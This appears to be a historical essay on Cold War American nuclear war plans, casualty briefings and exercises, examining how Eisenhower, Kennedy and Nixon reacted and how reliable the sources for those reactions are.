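# Senior leaders in Cold War nuclear exercises and the effect on their views

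## Nuclear war plans, exercises and the ways a leader can take part

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had detailed plans for nuclear war, and their military staffs rehearsed nuclear operations in exercises. Heads of government and defence chiefs seldom took part. Those who did listened to briefings, watched exercises or, in a few cases, made the simulated decisions themselves. Witnesses and later writers have described several of these leaders as shaken or changed by the experience, especially the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in 1972, President Ronald Reagan in 1982 and his secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, in 1983. Some writers also credit the experience with a change in nuclear policy. To judge these claims, readers need to know something about the plans, what the leaders did in the exercises, and who recorded their reactions and when.

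### The war plan

The American plan was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing for President John F. Kennedy, defined it as the plan for "the optimum employment of the US atomic delivery forces in the initial attack" on strategic targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Before the SIOP, separate commands planned their own nuclear strikes, and their target lists overlapped. The SIOP combined bombers, land-based missiles and submarine-launched missiles in one coordinated attack.

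The first version, SIOP-62, was named for fiscal year 1962 and took effect on 1 April 1961. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes the plan's scale using declassified documents. If American intelligence gave clear warning of a Soviet attack, the whole force could strike first, with more than 3,200 nuclear weapons against 1,060 targets. If the Soviet Union struck first, the forces on high alert could retaliate with 1,706 weapons against 725 targets. The targets included at least 130 cities. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the planners had put communist countries on a single list without distinguishing those at war with the United States from those at peace with it.

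Later versions of the plan divided the attack into options. *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005) describes five by the Nixon years, which differed in whether the United States struck first and in how much it hit. The narrowest, available only as a first strike, was aimed at nuclear forces outside cities and at high-level control centres. Every other option added conventional forces outside cities, and the broadest also added nuclear forces inside cities and most urban industry. In 1971 the narrowest option still required about 3,200 bombs and warheads, aimed at 1,700 installations, while the broadest required about 4,200, aimed at 6,500. One insider called the options "five choices for massive retaliation". A president could also order a withhold, which exempted a category of targets such as a capital city or an entire country. For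 briefings and exercises, American planners wrote the RISOP, a hypothetical Soviet plan for attacking the United States.

Most of this knowledge is indirect. The National Security Archive (2007), a research institute at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents, noted that the government had never declassified a SIOP. Historians work from briefing texts, official histories and memoranda about the plan, often with the key passages blacked out.

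### Who could give the order, and how fast

Only the president has the legal authority to order an American nuclear launch (Kos and Gibbons, *A Sobering Duty*, 2025). The president may ask military advisers for their opinion, but they must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). In Cold War documents, "National Command Authority" means the president and the secretary of defense together, the two officials from whom commanders received nuclear orders. A military aide followed the president with the "football", a briefcase containing the options and the procedures for choosing among them. However, documents collected by the National Security Archive (2020) also cover "pre-delegated" use, which a president authorized in advance in case of an emergency.

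Warning time depended on the weapon and the warning system. In the Nixon years, radar gave about 15 minutes' notice of incoming missiles. By 1982, satellites could detect a launch almost at once, and the briefers who prepared Reagan for his role assumed about 25 minutes' warning for intercontinental missiles and only "minutes" for missiles from submarines, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. The president had much less time than that to think, because officers first had to judge whether the warning was real, reach the president and present the options, and then had to send the order to the forces.

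A president could wait for the warheads to land and retaliate with whatever survived, or launch under attack, which meant firing after detecting an attack but before the warheads arrived. Launching under attack would save missiles that might otherwise be lost in their silos, but it risked starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, and the American warning system produced false alarms in both 1979 and 1980. William Odom, an officer on President Jimmy Carter's national security staff, raised doubts about the option in the fall of 1979, soon after it was added to the SIOP (National Security Archive, 2019). *All the King's Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, still lists time and psychological pressure among the main objections to leaving the decision to one person.

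### What "limited nuclear war" meant

Advocates of limited nuclear war imagined each side using a few weapons on selected targets and then stopping, or at least being able to stop. They argued that a threat to destroy the Soviet Union over a crisis in Europe or the Middle East was hard to believe, because carrying it out would bring destruction on the United States as well. A limited nuclear option, a planned strike on a small set of targets, would give the president something he might plausibly do. It would also leave the enemy with cities to lose, and so a reason to hold back. General Richard Yudkin of the Air Force made this argument in a 1969 speech that Burr reproduces. He accepted that pressure for all-out attack would grow on both sides once some weapons had been used, but he expected the pressure against such an attack to stay stronger.

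Sceptics questioned whether leaders would keep a nuclear war limited and whether their command systems would let them. R. Jack Smith, a senior CIA official, told a White House review group in 1969 that a Soviet attack with only a few missiles was the least likely contingency. A Pentagon study from the same period found that American command centres could carry out a preplanned attack well enough, but were not both survivable and capable enough to conduct a limited strategic war. This was a serious objection because a war can stay limited only if someone on each side can still give orders and communicate with the enemy.

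Soviet officers were at first even more dismissive. Andrian Danilevich, a retired general who had worked on strategy in the Soviet General Staff, described their thinking to Hines, Mishulovich and Shull in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a set of interviews commissioned by the Pentagon. For most of the 1970s, he said, the General Staff regarded Western theories of controlled escalation as either deception or the work of out-of-touch academics, and held that any nuclear use would bring a full strategic response. From about 1979 the staff did study limited use, but with little confidence that it would stay limited. Danilevich also disputed the usual American idea of where the limits lay. American short-range weapons could hit Poland and Czechoslovakia, while Soviet ones could hit only targets in Europe, so his colleagues considered a small strike on the United States itself to restore the balance.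 They saw such a strike as limited because its targets would be restricted in number and kind, though an American president might have seen it very differently.

James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense, used Soviet disbelief in limited nuclear war to argue for the American policy. He reasoned that if Soviet leaders expected any limited strike to end in all-out war, the mere existence of limited options would frighten them more (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). This works as an argument about deterrence, but it is no reason to think that a war would stop after the first few weapons. If the Soviet leaders meant what they said, it would not have stopped there.

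### Exercises and wargames

In a command post exercise, headquarters and decision-makers act out a war on paper and over their communications systems, without moving troops. A field training exercise deploys troops. In a free-play wargame, opposing teams choose their own moves and umpires judge the results, so the outcome isn't fixed beforehand. In a tabletop exercise, which is simpler, participants sit together and talk through their decisions as a scenario unfolds.

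"Command post" describes who takes part in an exercise and "free play" describes who controls the story, so a field exercise can be either scripted or free play. In *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance*, Blackwell (2020) counted 208 land-based nuclear exercises by the two superpowers between 1950 and 1990. The Soviet side relied mainly on one-sided, scripted command post exercises, which made up 59 of its 95. The United States and its allies preferred two-sided field exercises with free play, and 51 of the 113 American exercises were field exercises.

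If planners have scripted an enemy attack for the fourth day, it comes whatever the leader does. The leader may learn how little time there is and how large the damage would be, but cannot discover that his own policy led to the war. Free play can show him that, but its results depend on the umpires' assumptions and on how one opposing team happened to play. A disastrous game is therefore evidence of what might happen, but a poor guide to how likely it is.

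### Four forms of exposure

By far the most common way for a leader to take part is to be briefed. Every president from Kennedy to Reagan received a briefing on the SIOP, and Richard Nixon had his on 27 January 1969, a week after taking office. Other briefings dealt more with the consequences of a war than with the plan for fighting it. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a government body that estimated the losses on both sides in a nuclear war, briefed Kennedy on 20 July 1961, according to the National Security Archive's *After Briefing on Likely Death Tolls, JFK Remarked* (2014). In both kinds of briefing, leaders learn what the briefers choose to tell them, and SIOP briefings could mislead. Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, later wrote that the target planners of the early 1980s defined a "city" so that cities would have been obliterated even under an order to spare them.

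A leader can also watch while others play, as Reagan did when he visited the participants in Ivy League 82, a command post exercise of March 1982. Or the leader can leave the part to a stand-in, as when William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president in that same exercise. The stand-in then faces the decision, and the serving leader can learn about the experience only through a report or a conversation.

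In the fourth form, the leader makes the simulated decision in person. Officers running a 1972 exercise gave Brezhnev a button to launch missiles carrying dummy warheads. According to the writer Paul Bracken, Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the decisions in the 1983 wargame Proud Prophet.

Real episodes often mix these forms. Brezhnev heard a briefing on Soviet losses during the same exercise in which he received the button, and the evidence does not allow the effects of the two to be separated. In May 1969 Nixon took part in a test exercise aboard the airborne command post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a war, but the surviving description does not make clear how many of the decisions were his.

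### Grading the evidence

The best evidence of a leader's reaction is a document or diary entry made at the time, because later events could not have coloured it. H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, wrote in his diary on the day of that flight that it had been "pretty scary" and that Nixon had asked many questions, especially about the "kill results". The entry is still Haldeman's interpretation of Nixon's mood.

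Eyewitness recollection comes next. Danilevich said he was standing close to Brezhnev in 1972, but he described the scene to interviewers in 1990 and 1992. Hines and colleagues ranked transcripts of their taped interviews first, then records based on notes, then summaries that an interviewer wrote from memory. They acknowledged that time distorts recall and that people remember selectively, but argued that interviews can explain why officials made a decision, which archives rarely do. That is a fair defence of using interviews to study officials' reasoning, but a weaker one for relying on them for a single vivid scene, because the details that make a story memorable are also the most likely to be embellished in retelling.

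A second-hand account comes from someone who was not there, or who does not identify a witness. Such an account can be weak even if it appears soon after the event. For example, the *Wall Street Journal* described Ivy League 82 within weeks of the exercise but relied on unnamed officials.

Each grade applies to one claim rather than a whole episode, because claims about the same episode can rest on different kinds of evidence. An official log records that Reagan was in the Situation Room on 1 March 1982. The account of what he saw there comes from the memoir of Thomas Reed, the aide who had organised his briefings. The National Security Archive concludes that what Reagan thought of the exercise "remains unknown".

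### Three separate claims

Popular accounts tend not to distinguish between a leader being shaken, the leader's beliefs changing, and policy changing as a result. An eyewitness can establish that a leader was shaken. To show that the leader's beliefs changed, a historian needs evidence of what the leader thought both before and after. Reagan had feared and disliked nuclear weapons for years before 1982, so a briefing that horrified him may only have confirmed what he already believed. To show that policy changed as a result, a historian also needs evidence that the experience influenced the decision, and a reason to prefer that explanation to others, such as a change in the rival's leadership or in the weapons.

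Shock can also push policy in more than one direction. Kos and Gibbons reviewed each president's experience and found that presidents were generally horrified when they saw the plans for nuclear use, yet many kept relying on nuclear threats. Their first SIOP briefing startled Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger, and the White House responded by looking for nuclear options it could more credibly threaten to use.

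The table lists the main episodes. The last column gives the best evidence of the leader's reaction or, where the reaction is not well documented, of the event itself.

| Date | Leader | Form of exposure | Best surviving source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 1958 | Eisenhower | Briefed on the effects of a nuclear war | Record of the National Security Council meeting, in Burr (contemporary) |
| 20 July 1961 | Kennedy | Briefed on the effects of a nuclear war | Documents from the National Security Archive; a remark attributed to Kennedy |
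| September 1961 | Kennedy | Briefed on the SIOP | Briefing text by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (contemporary; event only) |
| 27 January 1969 | Nixon | Briefed on the SIOP | Partly declassified briefing text, in Burr (contemporary; event only) |
| 11 May 1969 | Nixon | Took part in an airborne exercise | Haldeman's diary (contemporary) |
| 1972 | Brezhnev | Briefed, then given a launch button | Danilevich's interviews with Hines and colleagues (recollection) |
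| Late February 1982 | Reagan | Briefed on the SIOP | Prepared outline (contemporary); Reed's memoir for the reaction (recollection) |
| 1 March 1982 | Reagan | Watched, with Rogers as stand-in | Official log for his presence (contemporary); Reed's memoir for what he saw (recollection) |
| Mid-1983 | Weinberger and Vessey | Made simulated decisions in person | Bracken's later account; official report still heavily censored |

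## Eisenhower and Kennedy: casualty estimates, evacuation drills and the first war plan

Until the mid-1950s, no president received regular estimates of what a nuclear war would do to both the United States and the Soviet Union. Studies made under Harry Truman dealt mainly with the damage American bombers could inflict and were not written for the president. Under Dwight Eisenhower, the job of producing regular estimates for the president went to the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small, secret body attached to the National Security Council, where the president met his senior advisers on foreign and military policy.

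### How the subcommittee made its estimates

The subcommittee began work in 1955, and Eisenhower made it permanent in May 1956, according to National Security Council minutes. Under the directive reproduced in the State Department's *NSC Report*, he appointed its director, the member agencies lent it staff, and members who disagreed with a finding could say so in footnotes.

Each year the staff imagined a war a few years ahead. They decided who would strike first and with how much warning, gave each side the forces it was likely to have by then, and worked through the exchange. For the 1963 report, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee gamed wars starting on 1 July of each year from 1964 to 1968, with the Americans striking first in some and the Soviets in others. The staff held each side's strategy constant so they could compare the results.

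The table draws on the summaries in the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014).

| Report | Imagined war | American deaths | Deaths on the other side | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Four versions of a Soviet attack in 1960 | 46 million with air defences ready, otherwise 85 million | No total in the summary | Both countries devastated |
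| 1958 | Soviet surprise attack in 1961 | 50 million | 71 million at once, 196 million after 30 days | "Balance of strength" with the United States |
| 1959 | Soviet attack in 1962, American forces already on alert | 60 million within a year | 96 million in the Soviet Union | Soviet losses greater, war still undecided |
| 1961 | Soviet surprise attack in autumn 1963 | 48 to 71 million killed outright | 67 million in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China after a month | Partly censored |
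| 1962 | War over Vietnam in 1965, with either side striking first | Millions | Millions | Balance favours the United States |
| 1963 | Wars in 1964–68, with either side striking first | "High casualties" | "High casualties" | Neither side escapes very severe damage |

The totals the president heard looked precise, but they depended heavily on the scenario and on many other debatable choices. In the 1957 report's scenario, agents set off hidden bombs in New York and Washington before the main attack, which gave American bomber crews enough warning to take off. The analysts assumed that those crews would aim at military targets, and they described the civilian deaths from blast and fallout as a "bonus". The summaries also seldom mention mass fires, which can do more damage than blast, and this omission made the war look less destructive than it would have been.

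### Eisenhower's diary, January 1956

Eisenhower recorded his reaction to one of these briefings in his diary the same day, 23 January 1956 (*Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower*). The entry describes what an atomic war with the Soviet Union would do to the United States. In the first of the two cases he summarised, the country had no warning until Soviet bombers reached the outer radar line. The economy collapsed and would take six months to a year to recover even partly, the federal government was wiped out, and about 65 per cent of the population needed medical care that most of them could not get. The Soviet Union suffered roughly three times as much damage.

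The second case allowed a month of general warning, though not of the exact date, and American losses hardly changed. Eisenhower called the picture of the fallout appalling and wrote that survival would mean "digging ourselves out of ashes". He saw attacking first during that month as the only way to reduce the losses greatly. He dismissed the idea because a surprise attack went against American tradition and he could not imagine Congress meeting in secret to declare war beforehand.

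This is the strongest evidence for either president, since Eisenhower gave his reasons as well as his reaction. It is weaker evidence that the briefing changed his mind. Two weeks later he told the National Security Council that he saw no clear alternative to "the drift toward war" and asked the members what they could do about it. That August he told them that a general war would paralyse both sides, and the minutes record that he "felt the problem was virtually unsolvable". Ira Chernus, who quotes both sets of minutes in *The Ironies Of Apocalypse Management*, traces this pessimism to Eisenhower's Cold War policy as a whole, in which he wanted complete control over a conflict that kept producing new crises and would not reconsider his basic aims. The January briefing may have deepened his pessimism, but the pessimism had other sources.

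### Operation Alert

By then Eisenhower had also rehearsed such a war in Operation Alert, an annual civil defence exercise in which officials practised their response to a nuclear attack. According to PBS, people in the "target" areas had to take cover for fifteen minutes, and newspapers reported the imaginary bombs and casualties the next day. In 1955 New York State made it an offence to stay in the open during the drill, with a fine of up to $500 and a year in jail. When the sirens sounded, 27 pacifists sat down in a Manhattan park in protest.

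The exercise of 15–17 June 1955 was the first in which the government actually left Washington, according to a *New York Times* passage quoted in *Civil Defense, 1955*. Eisenhower went to a tent camp outside the capital, and other officials dispersed to sites between 30 and 300 miles away. *Mock Atomic Attack To Test U.S. Cities* (1955), a press preview in Papers Past, reported that the planners had "hit" 49 of the country's 92 most important target cities and six more in its outlying territories. The president and cabinet were to spend three days on the problems of the first month of a nuclear war.

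During the exercise Eisenhower surprised his staff by proclaiming mock martial law over the whole country. Early that January his press secretary, Hagerty, had recorded him in *Diary Entry by the President's Press Secretary* predicting that police and fire services in a bombed city could not cope with the panic, and that the country would need disciplined reserves to "take over and preserve order". He therefore seems to have brought this belief to the exercise, although the exercise forced him to act on it and let others see how drastic it was.

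The rehearsal also left out much of what it was meant to simulate. The CIA's *IAC Plan for Operation Alert 1955* (1955), written for the committee that coordinated the intelligence agencies, told staff to carry on their daily wartime work as if no attack had taken place and Washington were still intact. The planners wanted to find out whether offices could function at relocation sites. An official could complete that task without learning much about how government would work after the capital was lost.

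The clearest documented result of Operation Alert 1955 was administrative. A paper for the cabinet meeting of 2 March 1956, listed by the Brennan Center (2021), concluded that the exercise had shown the need to prepare certain documents for the president in advance. Agencies were to decide which emergency actions were of "supreme national importance" and draft the paperwork. The improvised martial law may have been one reason. Such a documented link between a president's exercise and a change in practice is unusual, and the change here was better preparation for governing during a war.

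### What Eisenhower made of civil defence

Civil defence planners told the public that a prepared household could survive. Oakes (1993), in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality*, argues that this message supported deterrence, since Americans would accept the risk of nuclear war only if they thought they could live through it. Planners divided the response to an attack into tasks that each looked manageable, such as firefighting, first aid and mass feeding. Under their plans, the state would pay to protect essential officials, while families were responsible for protecting themselves.

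Evacuation was hard to defend even on the planners' own figures. A 1954 forerunner of the net evaluations estimated that evacuating cities would cut deaths from a high-altitude bomber attack from 9.6 million to 4.4 million. For a low-altitude attack, the National Security Archive gives 3.1 million deaths without evacuation and 5.1 million with it. If those figures are not reversed, evacuation could also have increased deaths, perhaps by catching people in the open. A senator from Detroit told a hearing that one freeway crash could pile up ten cars in normal traffic, and that in an attack he would "use the alleys".

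During one relocation exercise, a truck loaded with pigs pulled into the narrow road in front of Eisenhower's convoy, according to Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints*. More seriously, a 1962 Pentagon study found that the dozen officials in the line of succession were often all close enough to Washington to die in one attack on the city, and that a 100-megaton weapon would destroy a helicopter in flight anywhere within 50 miles of the White House.

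Eisenhower kept the drills going but did not share the confidence they were meant to inspire. He wrote in his diary that survival would mean digging out of the ashes, and in 1957 he rejected an outside panel's proposal for a national programme of fallout shelters costing about $25 billion. He thought preparations could help the government keep order and continue to function, but he did not believe they could make a general war tolerable, and he looked to deterrence to prevent one.

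### From a casualty briefing to SIOP-62

On 20 November 1958 Eisenhower heard the results of an imaginary Soviet attack with 553 nuclear weapons. In the scenario, fires burned out 169,000 square miles of the United States, and lethal radiation covered half the country at its greatest extent. The American reply followed Eisenhower's instruction to attack military forces and cities together. It hit every communist-bloc city of more than 25,000 people, including Moscow, which received 100 megatons, equivalent to 100 million tons of TNT.

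According to the minutes, Eisenhower noted that the attack would paralyse the Soviet Union and destroy its will to fight. He saw no need for "a 100 per cent pulverization of the Soviet Union", because there was "a human limit" to the devastation that people could endure. The National Security Archive interprets the minutes to mean that he thought the level of destruction was about right but did not want more. Gerard Smith of the State Department, who heard the same presentation, questioned the morality of the attack and the scale of the killing.

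Eisenhower then ordered a study of which targets would best deter the Soviet Union. Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey and the subcommittee's staff compared an attack on military targets, an attack on cities and industry, and an "optimum mix" of both. In October 1959 they recommended the mix, which they expected to cripple Soviet nuclear forces and government and to cause casualties among more than 35 per cent of the Soviet population and 15 per cent of the Chinese. They argued that the United States could then "prevail", which officially meant surviving as a nation while its enemies lost the will and ability to fight. They conceded that this would become doubtful once the Soviet Union had long-range missiles. The study nevertheless became the starting point for SIOP-62.

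Only one case from these years has documents connecting a president's briefing on estimated deaths to a major nuclear decision, and that decision led to the first SIOP. Eisenhower wanted to limit the destruction, but his request produced a plan with more than 1,000 targets.

### Kistiakowsky's report from Omaha

In November 1960 George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, visited Strategic Air Command headquarters in Omaha, where planners were finishing SIOP-62. He objected to how much certainty they demanded. Hickey's staff had called for at least a 90 per cent chance of achieving the intended damage to each target, and the Omaha planners adopted that figure or a higher one as their standard.

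The demand for a 90 per cent chance of destroying each target multiplied the number of weapons needed. Suppose that one weapon has a 75 per cent chance of reaching its target, the low end of the range in Hickey's study, and always destroys the target if it arrives. One weapon falls short of 90 per cent, but two have about a 94 per cent chance of success, because both fail only once in sixteen attempts (0.25 × 0.25). The planners must therefore assign two weapons, although both will usually arrive. Over hundreds of targets, this wastes many weapons and spreads far more fallout. Kistiakowsky also complained that the planners measured damage by blast alone and ignored fire, so they often ordered another strike on something that the first would already have burned down. Some Navy and Army leaders made the same charge of "overkill".

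Kistiakowsky reported to Eisenhower late that month. According to David Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the president told his naval aide, Captain E. P. Aurand, that the presentation had frightened the devil out of him. The remark fits Eisenhower's earlier comments on excessive destruction. But it depends on Aurand alone, and the Navy was fighting the Air Force over the plan, so it is weaker evidence than the 1956 diary or the 1958 council minutes.

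Eisenhower approved SIOP-62 before he left office. It at least gave him the single plan he had pressed for that summer. He also expected any war with the Soviet Union to become nuclear very quickly, so a plan for a smaller attack might have seemed to him only to make war look safer to start. Writing for the History News Network, Chernus attacks the image of Eisenhower as a "man of peace" and quotes him saying that "he would rather be atomized than communized". This is consistent with the horror in the diary, because Eisenhower could find the war appalling and still regard the threat of it as necessary.

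### The briefing of July 1961

Kennedy heard his first net evaluation on 20 July 1961, at a crowded meeting of the National Security Council during the Berlin crisis. In its scenario, Soviet submarines began a surprise attack in the autumn of 1963 by firing missiles at American bomber bases. Besides the deaths listed above, the evaluation projected that fallout dangerous enough to cause casualties would cover between 45 and 71 per cent of American homes. The staff wrote that the destruction would be "so vast as to practically defy accurate assessment".

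In his memoir, *As I Saw It* (1990), Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, called the briefing "an awesome experience" and recalled Kennedy's famous remark to him: "And we call ourselves the human race." Rusk heard the remark himself but published it 29 years later. The National Security Archive writes that Kennedy "may" have said this after the July briefing, while other writers place it after his SIOP briefing in September. The remark is good evidence that what Kennedy learned about nuclear war in 1961 dismayed him, but it doesn't reliably establish which briefing he was reacting to.

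Another recollection, from Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric, is less reliable. He remembered Kennedy walking out in the middle of a net evaluation briefing and said there was never another briefing. In fact, Kennedy attended one in August 1962, and the council heard another in September 1963. The walkout may still have happened, but Gilpatric could have exaggerated it, since he misremembered what followed.

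The closest thing to a contemporary record is a short memorandum that Colonel Howard Burris wrote for his superior, Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who had missed the meeting. The American Prospect (1994) printed it soon after it was declassified. Burris mentioned no outburst, but wrote that Kennedy asked whether anyone had assessed the damage from an American pre-emptive attack, what would happen if the United States struck in the winter of 1962, and how long people would have to stay in shelters. The answer to the last question was about two weeks. Kennedy then ordered everyone present to keep even the subject of the meeting secret.

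James Galbraith, who presented the memorandum with Heather Purcell, took it as a sign that the military was planning a first strike for 1963. The National Security Archive rejects that reading because the subcommittee analysed hypothetical wars and other officials wrote the war plans. The released summary confirms that the Soviet Union struck first in the 1961 scenario. Kennedy's questions still matter because they show that, even if he was horrified that morning, he was still thinking about the practical details of fighting a nuclear war, including one that the United States might begin.

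### The briefing of September 1961 and the search for choices

On 13 September General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed Kennedy on SIOP-62. The political scientist Scott Sagan published the prepared text in 1987, but it contains nothing about the president's reaction.

The plan's options differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare. They ranged from the alert force's 1,700 or so weapons, available at short notice, to the full 3,200 after 14 hours of preparation. The president could do little to choose a different kind of attack. Lemnitzer explained that the planners had designed SIOP-62 to be executed as a whole, and that leaving out a category of targets would make it less effective.

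Six days later Kennedy's military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, sent Lemnitzer a list of the president's questions. Kennedy wanted to know whether the plan could spare cities or centres of government, and if not, how soon the planners could add those options. He also asked how they would use a minimum force to attack only the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States, and whether the attack could achieve surprise. That September, White House staff were studying a small first strike of this kind in case the Berlin crisis led to war. That month, other officials played games about Berlin that the economist Thomas Schelling had designed.

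Kennedy's administration already wanted alternatives to all-out war months before his two alarming briefings. Taylor had argued for them in print in 1959. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, visited Omaha in February 1961, and in March he asked Hickey to study the forces required for different nuclear strategies. The dates therefore do not support the conclusion that the briefings made Kennedy demand more choices, though they probably made the need more vivid and his questions more exact. McNamara's own visit could have affected him, but he too arrived with a new administration's doubts about the existing strategy.

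Hickey's final report of December 1961 developed the idea of "controlled response". The United States would keep a protected reserve of weapons, use it to bargain during a war, and threaten Soviet cities to deter attacks on American ones. Charles Hitch, McNamara's comptroller, thought that Hickey had exaggerated the forces this required. He also warned that the proposed forces had "varying degrees of first-strike capability", so the Soviet Union might see them as preparation for an attack.

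McNamara had the plan revised as SIOP-63. The planners separated Soviet nuclear forces, other military targets and cities, so that a president could order an attack on the nuclear forces alone. They also made it possible to withhold attacks on particular countries and centres of government. The options remained very large, and later administrations looked for smaller ones.

Eisenhower and Kennedy learned of comparable death tolls but drew different practical conclusions. Eisenhower, who expected any war to escalate, approved a single massive attack as a deterrent. Kennedy hoped some wars might stop short of total destruction and asked for options that included striking first. Their existing beliefs about escalation explain the difference better than how shocked each man was.

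### "Nuclear stalemate"

The strongest evidence that a net evaluation influenced Kennedy's thinking dates from 12 September 1963. General Leon Johnson, then the subcommittee's director, told the National Security Council that neither side could avoid very severe damage in a full nuclear exchange, even if the United States struck first. According to the record of the meeting, Kennedy concluded that the superpowers had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that pre-emption no longer offered an advantage. In 1961 he had asked what a first strike could achieve, and a year later the subcommittee had still found the balance in America's favour, so the new briefing gave him a reason to change his assessment. This is better evidence than Rusk's anecdote because Kennedy's conclusion was recorded at the time, though he may already have been moving towards that view.

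Johnson suggested that nuclear war was now "impossible if rational men control governments". Rusk disagreed, arguing that if both sides believed that neither would use nuclear weapons, one might be tempted to push the other too far. The SIOP kept its option for a pre-emptive attack.

The subcommittee next studied how to control and end a nuclear war. One of Taylor's assistants, Colonel William Smith, warned that some readers might object that the study "makes the unreal seem possible". The subcommittee's last report, in 1964, looked at a crisis in Western Europe and suggested that a non-nuclear defence would be harder and more expensive than McNamara claimed. James Goodby, who worked on that report, recalled fifty years later that McNamara became visibly angry during the briefing. McNamara proposed abolishing the subcommittee, saying that other Pentagon offices already did the same work better,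 and President Johnson agreed.

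## Nixon, Ford and Carter: the search for smaller nuclear options

Richard Nixon inherited a war plan that had changed little since McNamara revised it for Kennedy. He could exclude cities or a whole country from an attack, but even the smallest option used thousands of weapons. Over the next eleven years officials tried to add smaller options, and their work led to two presidential directives. Nixon, who had shown only occasional interest in the subject, signed NSDM-242 in 1974. Jimmy Carter signed PD-59 in 1980, after rehearsing nuclear decisions more than any earlier president is known to have.

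### Nixon's briefing and the flight of May 1969

On 27 January 1969 Nixon had lunch at the Pentagon with his secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, and then heard a briefing on SIOP-4, the current version of the US nuclear war plan. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) reproduces the text that a Joint Staff colonel prepared for the briefing. The Air Force had removed key passages, and because the text was written beforehand, it does not record Nixon's reaction. According to a White House staff study from about the same week, American forces could kill 40 per cent of the Soviet population, or 90 million people, even after a Soviet first strike.

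In *The Nixon Administration, the 'Horror Strategy'*, Burr (2005) describes Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, as appalled by the plan's catastrophic scale. They also thought the plan useless as a threat in a regional crisis, and most of the later documents are about this practical problem.

The best evidence for Nixon's own feelings comes from his flight back from Florida on 11 May, aboard the airborne command post. The staff on board gave intelligence and operational briefings, which they interrupted to make the exercise realistic. According to Haldeman (1969), in *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection*, Nixon was slow to take an interest because he was preoccupied with a peace plan for Vietnam. Haldeman concluded from Nixon's later questions that he "obviously worries about the lightly tossed-about millions of deaths". Haldeman's phrase "pretty scary" may describe his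 own reaction rather than Nixon's. The entry does not mention Nixon asking for a different plan.

### Kissinger and the "horror strategy"

In February 1969 Kissinger suggested to the National Security Council that the superpowers might use "smaller packages" of weapons instead of massive attacks. In July he obtained Nixon's approval for a Pentagon study of how American forces would cope with less than all-out attacks. The Joint Chiefs, meanwhile, reported that the SIOP was fine as it was and that changing it would weaken it.

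In March 1970 Kissinger went to Strategic Air Command headquarters in Omaha for briefings on the nuclear war plan. General Bruce Holloway, the command's head, reported that the briefings had gone well and that his staff had "deliberately" left out some aspects of the plan. In a telephone call the same day, Kissinger seems to have complained that the so-called limited options still involved an "enormous number of missiles".

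That July, at a meeting with Nixon in San Clemente, Kissinger called the SIOP a "horror strategy" and asked for a study of how to reform it. Burr found that Nixon showed little enthusiasm, which weakens any account in which the January 1969 briefing led him to pursue reform. Nixon's foreign policy report to Congress that February had asked whether a president should be left with only the "mass destruction of enemy civilians", but Kissinger's staff had written it.

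In August 1970 Laird ordered the Joint Chiefs to analyse the SIOP, which took them until the following April. A White House committee drew on their work to conclude that American forces could not destroy much of the Soviet nuclear force, and so could do little to limit the damage to the United States. In early 1972 Laird asked John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, to lead a panel on whether the plans were flexible enough for a crisis. By that summer the panel had worked out a range of attacks from major to limited. Laird wanted quick approval before he left office, but Kissinger's aide Philip Odeen found the analysis of the limited options too thin. In February 1973 Kissinger ordered another review, which Foster also chaired.

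That August, Kissinger told a meeting of senior officials that to have no option except killing 80 million people was "the height of immorality". He wanted the Joint Chiefs to start planning as though Nixon had already signed a directive. Nixon signed one, NSDM-242, on 17 January 1974, nearly five years after his briefing. By then the Watergate scandal threatened his presidency, and Burr doubts that Nixon took much interest in what followed.

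### What a limited option was meant to do

NSDM-242 ordered planners to prepare a wide range of limited nuclear options. A small strike was supposed to show the enemy that the United States was serious but had a "desire to exercise restraint", in the hope of ending the war at a low level of destruction. If the enemy did not stop, the president would still have the large SIOP attacks, which would now aim to keep the Soviet Union from recovering as a major power by destroying the military, economic and political structures it would need. Kissinger contrasted this aim with the "wholesale destruction" of people and industry, but as Burr points out, he never explained how an attack could destroy an economy and spare the people in it.

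Several officials doubted that the Soviets would keep a nuclear conflict limited. General John Meyer, Holloway's successor in Omaha, did not expect them to regard anything beyond a few missiles as limited, particularly in a crisis. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, warned that they could escalate through misunderstanding. A State Department paper argued that the new options might weaken deterrence and make American leaders overconfident about using nuclear weapons. Kissinger wrote on it, "Good paper though I disagree with much of it."

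James Schlesinger, who had become secretary of defense in 1973, issued detailed guidance in April 1974. It set requirements for major, selected, regional and limited attacks but discussed the limited ones only in general terms. The next version of the nuclear war plan, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976. Carter's aides later complained that the planners had produced few really small options.

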